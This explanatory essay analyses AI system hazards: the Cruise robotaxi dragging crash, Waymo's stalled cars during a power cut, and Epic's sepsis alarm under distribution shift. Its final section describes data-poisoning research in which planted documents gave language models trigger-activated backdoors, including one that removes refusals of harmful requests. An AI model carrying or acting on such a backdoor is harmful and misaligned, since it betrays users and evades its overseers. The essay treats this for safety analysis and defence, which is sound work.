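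Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the impact may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Yet Exponent also calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. Koopman relies on that calculation, and his reading is better supported, because a car that reacted to the Nissan's collision would have had two seconds to spare. If the car reacted only to the woman landing in its lane, it had no time to spare. It took 0.53 seconds to issue the braking command and covered roughly two thirds of the distance to her in that time.

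A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent allows two to three seconds to react to an unexpected danger at night and at least 1.1 seconds to brake, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds, and only 2.9 seconds were available. But after the impact, the car drove on. Exponent says an attentive human would have known that the car had hit something and would have investigated first.

### The wrong perception and the designed response

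After a collision, Cruise's software responded according to what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. In some cases the car stayed where it was, but in many others it pulled over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash.

The software worked out where an impact had occurred from the positions of objects it had tracked just beforehand. It had tracked the woman only intermittently since the Nissan hit her, and just before this impact the car's lidars, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore wrongly recorded a side impact and selected a pull-over instead of an emergency stop.

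This choice depended on the location of the impact. The software's failure to recognise her as a person did not affect it, because Cruise had programmed the software to treat anything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian when responding to a collision. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout the dragging, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

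The map also mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane, where a pull-over is supposed to end. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not accept its position as a place to stop, and the car drove on.

The pull-over was a design choice, and Koopman thinks it was a poor one because the car had recent data suggesting that a vehicle had struck a pedestrian nearby and that its own software had then lost track of her. He argues that the car should not have moved without approval from Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona. They connected within about five seconds, but the car had started moving a twentieth of a second after it stopped. He suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic had encouraged Cruise to move its cars out of the way quickly. In a later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he adds that waiting for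 remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging.

The car made its second stop because its software treated a mismatch in wheel speeds as a mechanical problem, not because it recognised a person. The pedestrian's body had resisted the car's movement and made a wheel slip. If the car had not stopped then, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Exponent calls the side-impact classification the root cause of the second movement, but better sensors were only one of several ways to prevent the dragging. The car would have stayed put if the software had located the pedestrian correctly. Even with the wrong location, it would have stayed put if Cruise had required it to wait, and probably if the map had been right.

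The wrong classification is a failure mode of the collision detector, whose function was to locate an impact. A car that may drive off with somebody underneath it is a hazard. The crash involved no known threat. The Nissan's driver fled, but neither investigation suggests that the driver meant to hit anyone.

### Two standards for car safety

The car industry uses separate International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards for malfunctions and inadequate designs. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers danger from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a faulty chip that disables the brakes. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers danger that arises without such a malfunction because the intended design or the technology's capabilities are inadequate for the situation.

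ISO 21448 calls these shortcomings functional insufficiencies and distinguishes two kinds. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what a sensor or algorithm can do, and an insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for. The Cruise crash involved both. The collision detector was not capable of locating the woman, and the rule for pulling over did not account for a person the detector might have failed to locate. The mislabelled map is harder to classify, because it was neither a limit of the technology nor a decision about how the car should behave.

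Engineers following the standard should also look for dangerous scenarios they do not yet know about. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". He argues that developers' feelings about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical analysis.

ISO 26262 offers a way to rate how much protection a dangerous event needs. Analysts give it scores for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Exposure has a narrower meaning here than in the risk equation: it is how often a vehicle is in a situation where a malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability is how easily the driver or the people in danger could avoid the harm. For a malfunction that makes a driverless car move with a person trapped underneath, the scores might be:

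| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | The injuries could be fatal |
| Exposure | E1 | Very few journeys involve a person trapped under the car |
| Controllability | C3 | The car has no driver, and the trapped person cannot get away |

These scores give a grade of A, the least demanding of the standard's four safety integrity levels. With the same severity and controllability, E2 would give B, E3 C, and E4 D, the most demanding level. The grade therefore depends heavily on how the analyst describes the situation. "A person is trapped under the car" is very rare, but "a pedestrian is close to the car" happens on almost every trip through central San Francisco and would score E4. The standard warns against dividing situations so finely that the grade comes out too low.

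Cruise would use this grade to decide how rigorously to guard against a malfunction that triggered the pull-over. The grade would not cover the actual crash, because nothing malfunctioned, and ISO 21448 has no equivalent grades.

### Analysing the pull-over with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to avoid and works back to the commands that could cause them. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that the method also covers accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components that have not failed. FMEA could have identified the wrong impact location as a failure mode of the collision detector. But an analyst who asked only how each part might fail could easily overlook the pull-over, which worked as intended.

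STPA defines a hazard more narrowly than Hendrycks does. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines it as a system state that will lead to a loss under a particular set of worst-case conditions in the system's surroundings. Hendrycks counts a shark as a hazard. An STPA analyst working for a beach operator, who can close the beach but cannot control the shark, would treat the shark as part of the surroundings and define the hazard as swimmers being in water where sharks may be.

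For the robotaxi, the loss to avoid is death or injury, and one hazard is that the car moves while the position of a nearby person is unknown. Analysts using STPA assume that somebody is under the car, even though most of the time nobody will be. A second hazard is that the car stands still where it obstructs traffic or emergency vehicles.

The analyst next draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. Cruise's driving software commands the car and receives data from its sensors and map, and the remote assistants can intervene. The analyst then examines each command. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) gives the example of a computer that commands a shift into park while the vehicle is moving. This description names the controller, the command and the context that makes the command unsafe. Four questions help the analyst find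 such contexts, and the table applies them to "pull over".

| Question | When it would be unsafe | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| What if the software does not give the command? | The car has had a minor collision in a busy lane and nobody is near it | Another vehicle hits the car, or an ambulance cannot pass |
| What if it gives the command? | A person is under the car | The car drags the person |
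| What if the timing or order is wrong? | The car moves before a remote assistant has looked, or after rescuers have gathered round it | The car injures somebody whom a check would have revealed |
| What if the command lasts too long or ends too soon? | The car keeps moving after its wheels meet resistance, or stops halfway across a lane | The car drags a person further, or obstructs two lanes |

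The crash matches the second row. It also matches the third and fourth, because the car moved before anyone could look and took about five seconds to stop for good after a wheel began to spin. In STPA's last step, the analyst asks why the software might give an unsafe command. The causes here include a wrong impact location, an undetected person and a wrong map. Each cause leads to a requirement. Koopman's requirement is that the car should not move after a collision until the position of every pedestrian and cyclist is known, including anyone who might be underneath.

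The table was written with hindsight, and an analyst in 2022 might not have thought of a person under the car. But STPA does not use probabilities, so Cruise's staff could not have dismissed the scenario just because it was unlikely. For the same reason, STPA cannot show how long the car should wait when the first row gives a reason to move and the second gives a reason to wait.

### What the regulators did

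California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because of what Cruise had told it. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise staff played, or tried to play, the full video in the meetings, but poor internet connections probably disrupted it in three of them, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Cruise's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, also omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead the regulators, but called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

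Cruise then recalled the software. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 vehicles and lists all of them as having the defect. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was after the 2 October collision. The update changed how the cars responded after a collision, so it did not address Koopman's criticism of how the car approached the crosswalk.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that by January 2024 the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. The penalties that followed had more to do with Cruise's reporting than with its engineering. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports, and in November it admitted submitting a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General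 Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December.

Cruise had meanwhile recalled its software because its cars might brake too readily, which can also cause a crash. *Software may cause unexpected braking*, a record of the August 2024 recall, covers 1,194 vehicles that might brake suddenly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind.

### When stopping was the danger: Waymo in December 2025

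On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of cars in the city. Some stopped at the affected junctions, and others stopped in the middle of the junctions, so drivers had to swerve around the cars.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a surge of requests, and delays in answering them added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

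Suppose Waymo's assistants can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10 (these figures are invented). If an outage raises the number to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach an assistant. The waiting cars together block the streets, even though each one is following a cautious rule.

*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a hearing the following March, says that staff or emergency workers had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. Three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. The authority also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is hard to reconcile with Fortune's figure of hundreds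 unless the authority counted some cars more than once.

Waymo gives a more favourable account, saying that pausing the service and directing its cars to pull over ensured that they did not obstruct emergency vehicles "during the peak of the recovery effort". That wording does not rule out obstructions before the pause, and Waymo apologised at the hearing for the disruption. It declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote assistants it had for each car.

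The backlog may not have been the only cause. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that the power cut could have interrupted wireless communications, or that the cars could have rejected the assistants' advice. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is difficult to solve if the company manages each car separately. Smith has long wanted a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Both cases support him, because Cruise's car drove over a person to reach such a condition, and Waymo's cars could stand in a junction and put other people at risk.

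They also complicate Koopman's advice to wait for remote confirmation. Waiting a few seconds would probably have spared the woman in San Francisco much of her injury, but waiting for confirmation clogged the city during the power cut. The advice still makes sense after a collision, which is rare and seldom affects many cars at once. It works less well when traffic lights go dark, because an outage affects hundreds of cars together. Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross "more decisively". That should reduce the backlog, but it also means fewer human checks.

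### Can a system do harm while meeting its designers' intent?

The Waymo cars that waited for confirmation were doing what their designers had asked. Khlaaf uses this kind of case to distinguish safety from alignment, the effort to make AI systems' goals and behaviour match human values. She considers alignment a type of system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety means preventing the system from harming people, the environment or property, even when it meets its requirements. She says treating the two as the same has allowed developers to "abdicate safety".

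Alignment researchers could reply that she defines intent too narrowly. Nobody at either company wanted a Waymo car to delay an ambulance or a Cruise car to drag a pedestrian. If the designers' intent includes avoiding such outcomes, both companies specified it incompletely, and better alignment work would have included the missing part. On this view, the pull-over rule is another case of goal misspecification.

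Khlaaf anticipates part of this reply. She argues that developers who write harm prevention into a system's goals still need risk assessments and additional oversight, because complex systems that meet well-meant specifications will produce unexplored dangers. She recommends that developers define the conditions in which a system is meant to work and examine its hazards within them. For Waymo, listing "dark traffic signal" among those conditions would not have been enough without also considering a night when a third of the city lost power.

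The reply is right about what the companies wanted, but designers cannot tell from a broad statement of intent which situations will violate it. Cruise could have written "do not injure pedestrians" at the top of its specification and still programmed the same pull-over. Alignment can help more if it produces a system that can apply such a goal to situations its designers never listed. Such a car might have stayed where it was because it could not identify what it had hit. It would still have needed a way to detect whether anyone was underneath before it could safely move again.

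## Distribution shift as a hazard: a hospital's sepsis alarm

Waymo's confirmation rule worked in small power cuts but not in a large one, and machine-learning models can fail in the same way when conditions change. A hospital sepsis alarm that the University of Michigan switched off in April 2020 is a good test of Hendrycks's view that distribution shift is a hazard.

The alarm warns of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to a severe infection damages its organs. Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model combines a patient's data into a score from 0 to 100. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score represents the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours, and Michigan's staff received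 an alert when it was 6 or higher. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the training data came from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

### A weak alarm before the pandemic

The model was already performing poorly at Michigan before COVID-19. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients there between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%).

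The researchers measured discrimination using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's model scored 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in the company's documentation.

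The alarm went off in 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis, and in most of those the clinicians had acted without needing the alarm. The alarm identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 hospitalisations it flagged.

Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model first and had used a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at the low threshold.

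Distribution shift may explain part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, since the training data came from other hospitals and earlier years. But Epic and Michigan also measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says Epic's analysis was not wrong but used billing codes alone to identify sepsis.

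The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 Michigan patients, which found another problem. The model looks accurate when researchers include predictions it makes after patients have been tested or treated for sepsis, by which time a clinician already suspects it.

### What happened in April 2020

Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were far too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts "spurious" and attribute them to distribution shift, saying that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Co-author Karandeep Singh chairs the hospital committee that decided to pause the alerts.

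Singh also later helped count the alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's.

| Week, relative to the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
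| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so many low-risk patients were missing. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts spread over the remaining 6,634 patients would come to only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual or whom the model misclassified.

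The count does not show which of those two possibilities is correct, because Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were right. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been for patients in real danger. The claim that the alerts were spurious therefore rests on the judgement of the hospital's staff rather than on a published measurement.

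The pause was reasonable either way. Nurses could not keep up with the alerts, and hospitals had built their responses around bacterial sepsis, so those responses may not suit a patient with a virus. Michigan also gave up little by pausing an alarm that had missed two thirds of cases the year before. It later resumed using the old model, then moved to a new version in November 2024.

### The revised model in 2025 and 2026

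The second version of Epic's sepsis alarm, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used it, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% (at Michigan) and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

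The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis during their first hour and before a blood count was available. The researchers left them out because the model is unreliable in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of the cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

Other tests gave similar results for whole hospital stays. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports on a locally trained copy of the model that ran at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts with its scores hidden from clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters, its AUROC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, which researchers commonly use, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two official American definitions.

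Tuttle, Maas and colleagues reported less encouraging results in a June 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The AUROC was 0.86 when they judged each hospitalisation by its highest relevant score, but only 0.62 when they judged the scores hour by hour, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Their copy of the model had no local training, which may be one reason the hourly result is worse than in the other two studies. Still, a nurse deals with alerts one at a time, so the hourly figure is closer to her experience.

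### Three forms of shift

Let x stand for the information a model receives about a patient and y for the outcome, here whether she develops sepsis. The probability of a particular combination can be written in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y∣x) = P(y) × P(x∣y)

The model estimates P(y∣x), the probability of the outcome given the information. The three main forms of shift differ in which of these terms changes between training and use.

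| Form | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the inputs (covariate shift) | P(x) | P(y∣x) | More patients have a fever, but a fever implies the same risk of sepsis |
| Shift in outcome frequency (label shift) | P(y) | P(x∣y) | Sepsis becomes rarer, but patients who have it look the same as before |
| Shift in the relation (concept shift) | P(y∣x) | Possibly P(x) | As many patients have a fever, but a virus now causes more of the fevers |

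A single event can cause all of these shifts. The cancelled operations of 2020 changed the alarm's inputs, and COVID-19 may have changed both how common sepsis was and how strongly a fever indicated it.

Distribution shift can occur even when the patients stay the same. Finlayson and colleagues list changes in technology and behaviour as causes, alongside changes in population and setting. A routine update to a hospital's record system can change how the software defines a variable, so the model receives different inputs for identical patients. Payment rules can also matter, since hospitals documented more sepsis when insurers paid for it differently from other causes of death. The recorded frequency of sepsis also depends on how it is defined. Dutta and colleagues found 5,832 cases by one definition and 2,366 by another in the same set of encounters.

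### When sepsis becomes rarer

A shift in outcome frequency can make an alarm much less trustworthy without any change to the model. Suppose an alarm has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it goes off for 80% of patients with sepsis, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of those without. The share of alarms that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is

correct share = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

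where prevalence is the share of patients who have sepsis. The table shows what happens among 10,000 patients if it falls from 7% to 2%.

| | Prevalence 7% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 700 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 560 | 160 |
| Missed cases | 140 | 40 |
| False alarms | 930 | 980 |
| All alarms | 1,490 | 1,140 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 38% | 14% |

A nurse used to find sepsis in more than one in three alarms and now finds it in one in seven. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because most patients never had sepsis.

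This kind of shift is easy to correct if the hospital knows the new prevalence. For any patient, the odds of sepsis (the probability that she has it divided by the probability that she doesn't) change by a fixed factor:

factor = [0.02 ÷ 0.98] ÷ [0.07 ÷ 0.93] ≈ 0.27

A score that used to mean a 30% risk now means about 10%. The ranking of patients stays the same, so the hospital can recalibrate the scores without retraining the model. Recalibration wouldn't be enough if the relationship between fever and sepsis changed, because some patients' risks would rise relative to others'.

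In practice, prevalence seldom changes without a change in sensitivity or specificity. Tuttle and colleagues found sepsis in 0.7% of hospitalisations of patients under 34 and in 7.0% of those of patients over 69. Alarms were correct 13.7% of the time for the older group and 22.9% for the younger, although the older group's higher prevalence would have made its alarms correct far more often if sensitivity and specificity had been the same in both groups. The alarms did worse in the older group because specificity was 67.8% there, compared with 99.2% in the younger group. Older patients without sepsis presumably have more of the symptoms and abnormal results that set off the alarm.

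### Is the shift a hazard or a cause?

Hendrycks calls the changed environment the hazard. Another analyst could call it a cause, call the wrong alarms a failure mode, and call a patient deteriorating without treatment the hazard. Each set of labels directs a hospital's attention to a different part of the problem.

| Situation | If shift is the hazard | If shift is a cause | What the hospital would monitor |
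|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or data differ from the training data | Hazard | Cause | Case mix, new diseases, test methods, software updates |
| The alarm is wrong or silent | Failure mode | Failure mode | Correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases |
| A patient with sepsis deteriorates untreated | Harm | Hazard | Time from first signs to treatment, whether or not the alarm went off |

Labelling distribution shift a hazard, as Hendrycks does, gives an early warning. A hospital that treated a changed environment as dangerous in itself could have reviewed its alarm when the first COVID-19 patient arrived, weeks before nurses complained.

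But a hospital that looked only for changes would have noticed nothing in 2019, when the patients were ordinary and the alarm was missing two thirds of sepsis cases. Switching the alarm off in April 2020 raises another difficulty for Hendrycks's label. It removed the danger that a shift would mislead the model, because nobody was using the model, but patients with sepsis were as ill as before and had lost one means of detection, however poor. A hospital that regards untreated deterioration as the hazard has to ask what will replace the alarm.

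The second labelling also fits ISO 21448 better, which says that a situation exposes a limitation of the system and that both contribute to the accident. An STPA analyst would reach a similar result, since the hospital can control how it cares for patients but not whether there is a pandemic.

Hendrycks's label, "hazard", still makes sense for Epic, the company that builds the model. Epic does not treat patients, so a changed hospital is a source of danger outside its system, much as a hot motor is for the maker of a valve. The hospital's system includes the patients, so for the hospital, distribution shift is better described as a cause, provided that staff still watch for it.

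### The four risk factors

The risk equation helps show how a shift can affect patients. The hazardous event here is that a patient with sepsis goes untreated because staff trusted a silent alarm. Its probability depends on how often the alarm misses a case and how often staff then miss it too. Exposure is the number of patients for whom staff rely on the alarm instead of their own checks, and the number of hours they do so. Severity depends on how long treatment is delayed. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality. Vulnerability depends on the patient's age and general health.

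During the pandemic, fewer patients were in hospital, which reduced exposure, but those who remained were generally sicker and so more vulnerable. The factors also affect one another. If nurses learn from false alarms to ignore the screen, they may also miss a correct one, so the probability of an untreated case can rise even when the model's sensitivity is unchanged.

Hospitals often try to reduce the burden of alerts by silencing further ones for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this in their 2026 validation, where silencing for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, although most of the remaining ones were false. Tuttle and colleagues found that silencing for eight hours lowered the hourly AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They suspect that an early false alarm suppresses a later, useful one. The result comes from one health system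 and a model without local training, but it is reason enough for a hospital to test a silencing rule on its own records before using it.

### What drift monitoring can detect

Drift monitoring means checking regularly whether a model's inputs, outputs or accuracy have changed. The quickest method compares current inputs with the training data, for example the share of patients who have a fever. It needs no diagnoses, so it can raise a warning within a day. It can reveal a new mix of patients or a faulty software update, but it will also flag many harmless changes. It will miss a change in the relation between fever and sepsis if the inputs themselves don't change.

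Alert volume is just as quick to measure, and the University of Michigan recommends watching for sudden increases, but the raw number can be misleading. In the week after the first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals had slightly fewer alerts a day than before (911, down from 921) because they had fewer patients, even though the share of patients with an alert had already risen from 9% to 11%. In the calculation above, the number of alarms falls by almost a quarter while the alarm becomes much less trustworthy, so a hospital that watched only the volume might think the alarm had improved.

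A hospital needs patient outcomes to check whether its alarms are right, and those outcomes arrive late. The Sepsis-3 criteria that Wong and colleagues used in 2026 require a culture of body fluid, at least two doses of antibiotics and signs of organ dysfunction, with time windows measured in days. Staff can confirm that the absence of an alert was correct for a whole stay only after the patient has left without developing sepsis. Patients with sepsis at Michigan stayed for a median of 7.5 days. In the spring of 2020, the share of patients with an alert more than doubled in three weeks, so a report based on completed stays could have arrived when nurses were already overwhelmed.

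The alarm also affects the recorded outcomes. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders then help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Patients with sepsis whom nobody treats are never counted. Wong and colleagues checked whether alerts were inflating the count by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new model's introduction, and found no significant difference. A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham avoids this inflation, but only until the hospital switches the alerts on.

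Whether monitoring detects a shift also depends on the statistic used. Dutta and colleagues calculated the model's accuracy weekly for almost six months in 2024 and detected no drift. One of their measures, the AUROC, does not depend on how common sepsis is, so it would stay the same if sepsis became rarer and the share of alarms that were correct fell from 38% to 14%. They also tracked a measure based on precision, which is another name for that share, and this measure would have fallen.

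A small change in the share of correct alarms can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If a hospital has 100 alarms a week and 38% are correct on average, chance will often move the weekly number of correct alarms by five in either direction. The hospital would notice a fall to 14 at once but might need months to confirm a fall to 33.

Nurses noticed the problem in April 2020. Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals make it easy for clinicians to report odd behaviour and tell them what came of the report. They also advise running a model silently before using it in a new setting. The remedy for a shift depends on its cause. Recalibration may be enough if a disease has become rarer, but after an unexpected event staff may need to switch the model off temporarily. None of these checks can by itself show whether the data changed by accident or because somebody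 tampered with them.

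## Data poisoning as a threat

Data poisoning, Hendrycks's AI example of a threat, means deliberately planting training data that makes a model misbehave. It differs from the flattering chatbot, the robotaxi crash and the sepsis alarm because somebody wants the model to fail. Much of the research concerns backdoors, where a model behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger, and then does what the attacker trained it to do.

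*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first data poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that identified computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Language models give attackers a new opportunity because companies train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would have made large models the hardest to poison because they train on the most text.

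### The experiment of October 2025

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which that assumption failed for every model. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British centre for data science and AI.

The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in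 total.

The planted documents trained a model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it right after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from raw text. Many other backdoors are hard to measure until the model has been trained further.

Their measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

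perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ)]

Here N is the number of tokens, and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the text before it. A perplexity of 50 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as hard as guessing among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the two sets of continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had visibly deteriorated by that point.

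The attack failed at every model size with 100 planted documents but worked at every size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. The table covers the models that were trained on 250 planted documents and the standard amount of text. The last column gives approximate readings from Anthropic's charts.

| Parameters | Tokens of text | Planted share of the text | Planted documents read before the backdoor appeared |
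|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 190 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 110 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140–150 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 140–150 |

The largest model was trained on almost 22 times as much text as the smallest, but poisoning it took no more planted documents. An earlier study assumed the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same average length as the planted ones.

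The researchers tried only three quantities, and the attack starts to work somewhere between 100 and 250, so 250 is an approximate threshold. The smallest model took the longest to learn the backdoor, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution by clean text.

Two further experiments support the idea that the number of planted examples matters more than their share. In one, researchers taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Even when they varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had been trained on.

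The other experiment tested a more harmful behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. A given number of planted examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and it scored about the same on standard tests as a model without the backdoor.

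### What the experiment leaves open

Companies sell models far larger than 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for them. It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough to plant more complex behaviour, such as writing code with security holes. Earlier researchers found such behaviour harder to plant than gibberish.

The biggest gap is that Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into a helpful assistant. They describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In their German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed varied with how they had mixed the planted examples into the data, but they had only three cases, too few to explain why.

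The researchers also put the planted documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to find a way to get them in. Anthropic argues that this was always the attacker's main difficulty, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. But getting access may not be very hard. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of a common training dataset. In a dataset as large as the one used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.27% would be about 700 million tokens, while 250 planted documents contain 420,000.

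The researchers measured a vulnerability by poisoning their own models. The experiment itself involved no threat by Hendrycks's definition, since they meant nobody any harm. To judge the threat, an analyst also needs to know who might exploit the vulnerability and why.

### Building the threat model

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, with what aims and means, and through which weaknesses. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends starting with the assets that need protection, not with a list of attacks. Suppose a company is building an AI assistant that reads suppliers' websites and prepares payments. The company's assets include its money, its suppliers' bank details and its staff's trust in what the assistant tells them. At this stage the team also decides what the assistant must never do, such as pay a new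 account without approval.

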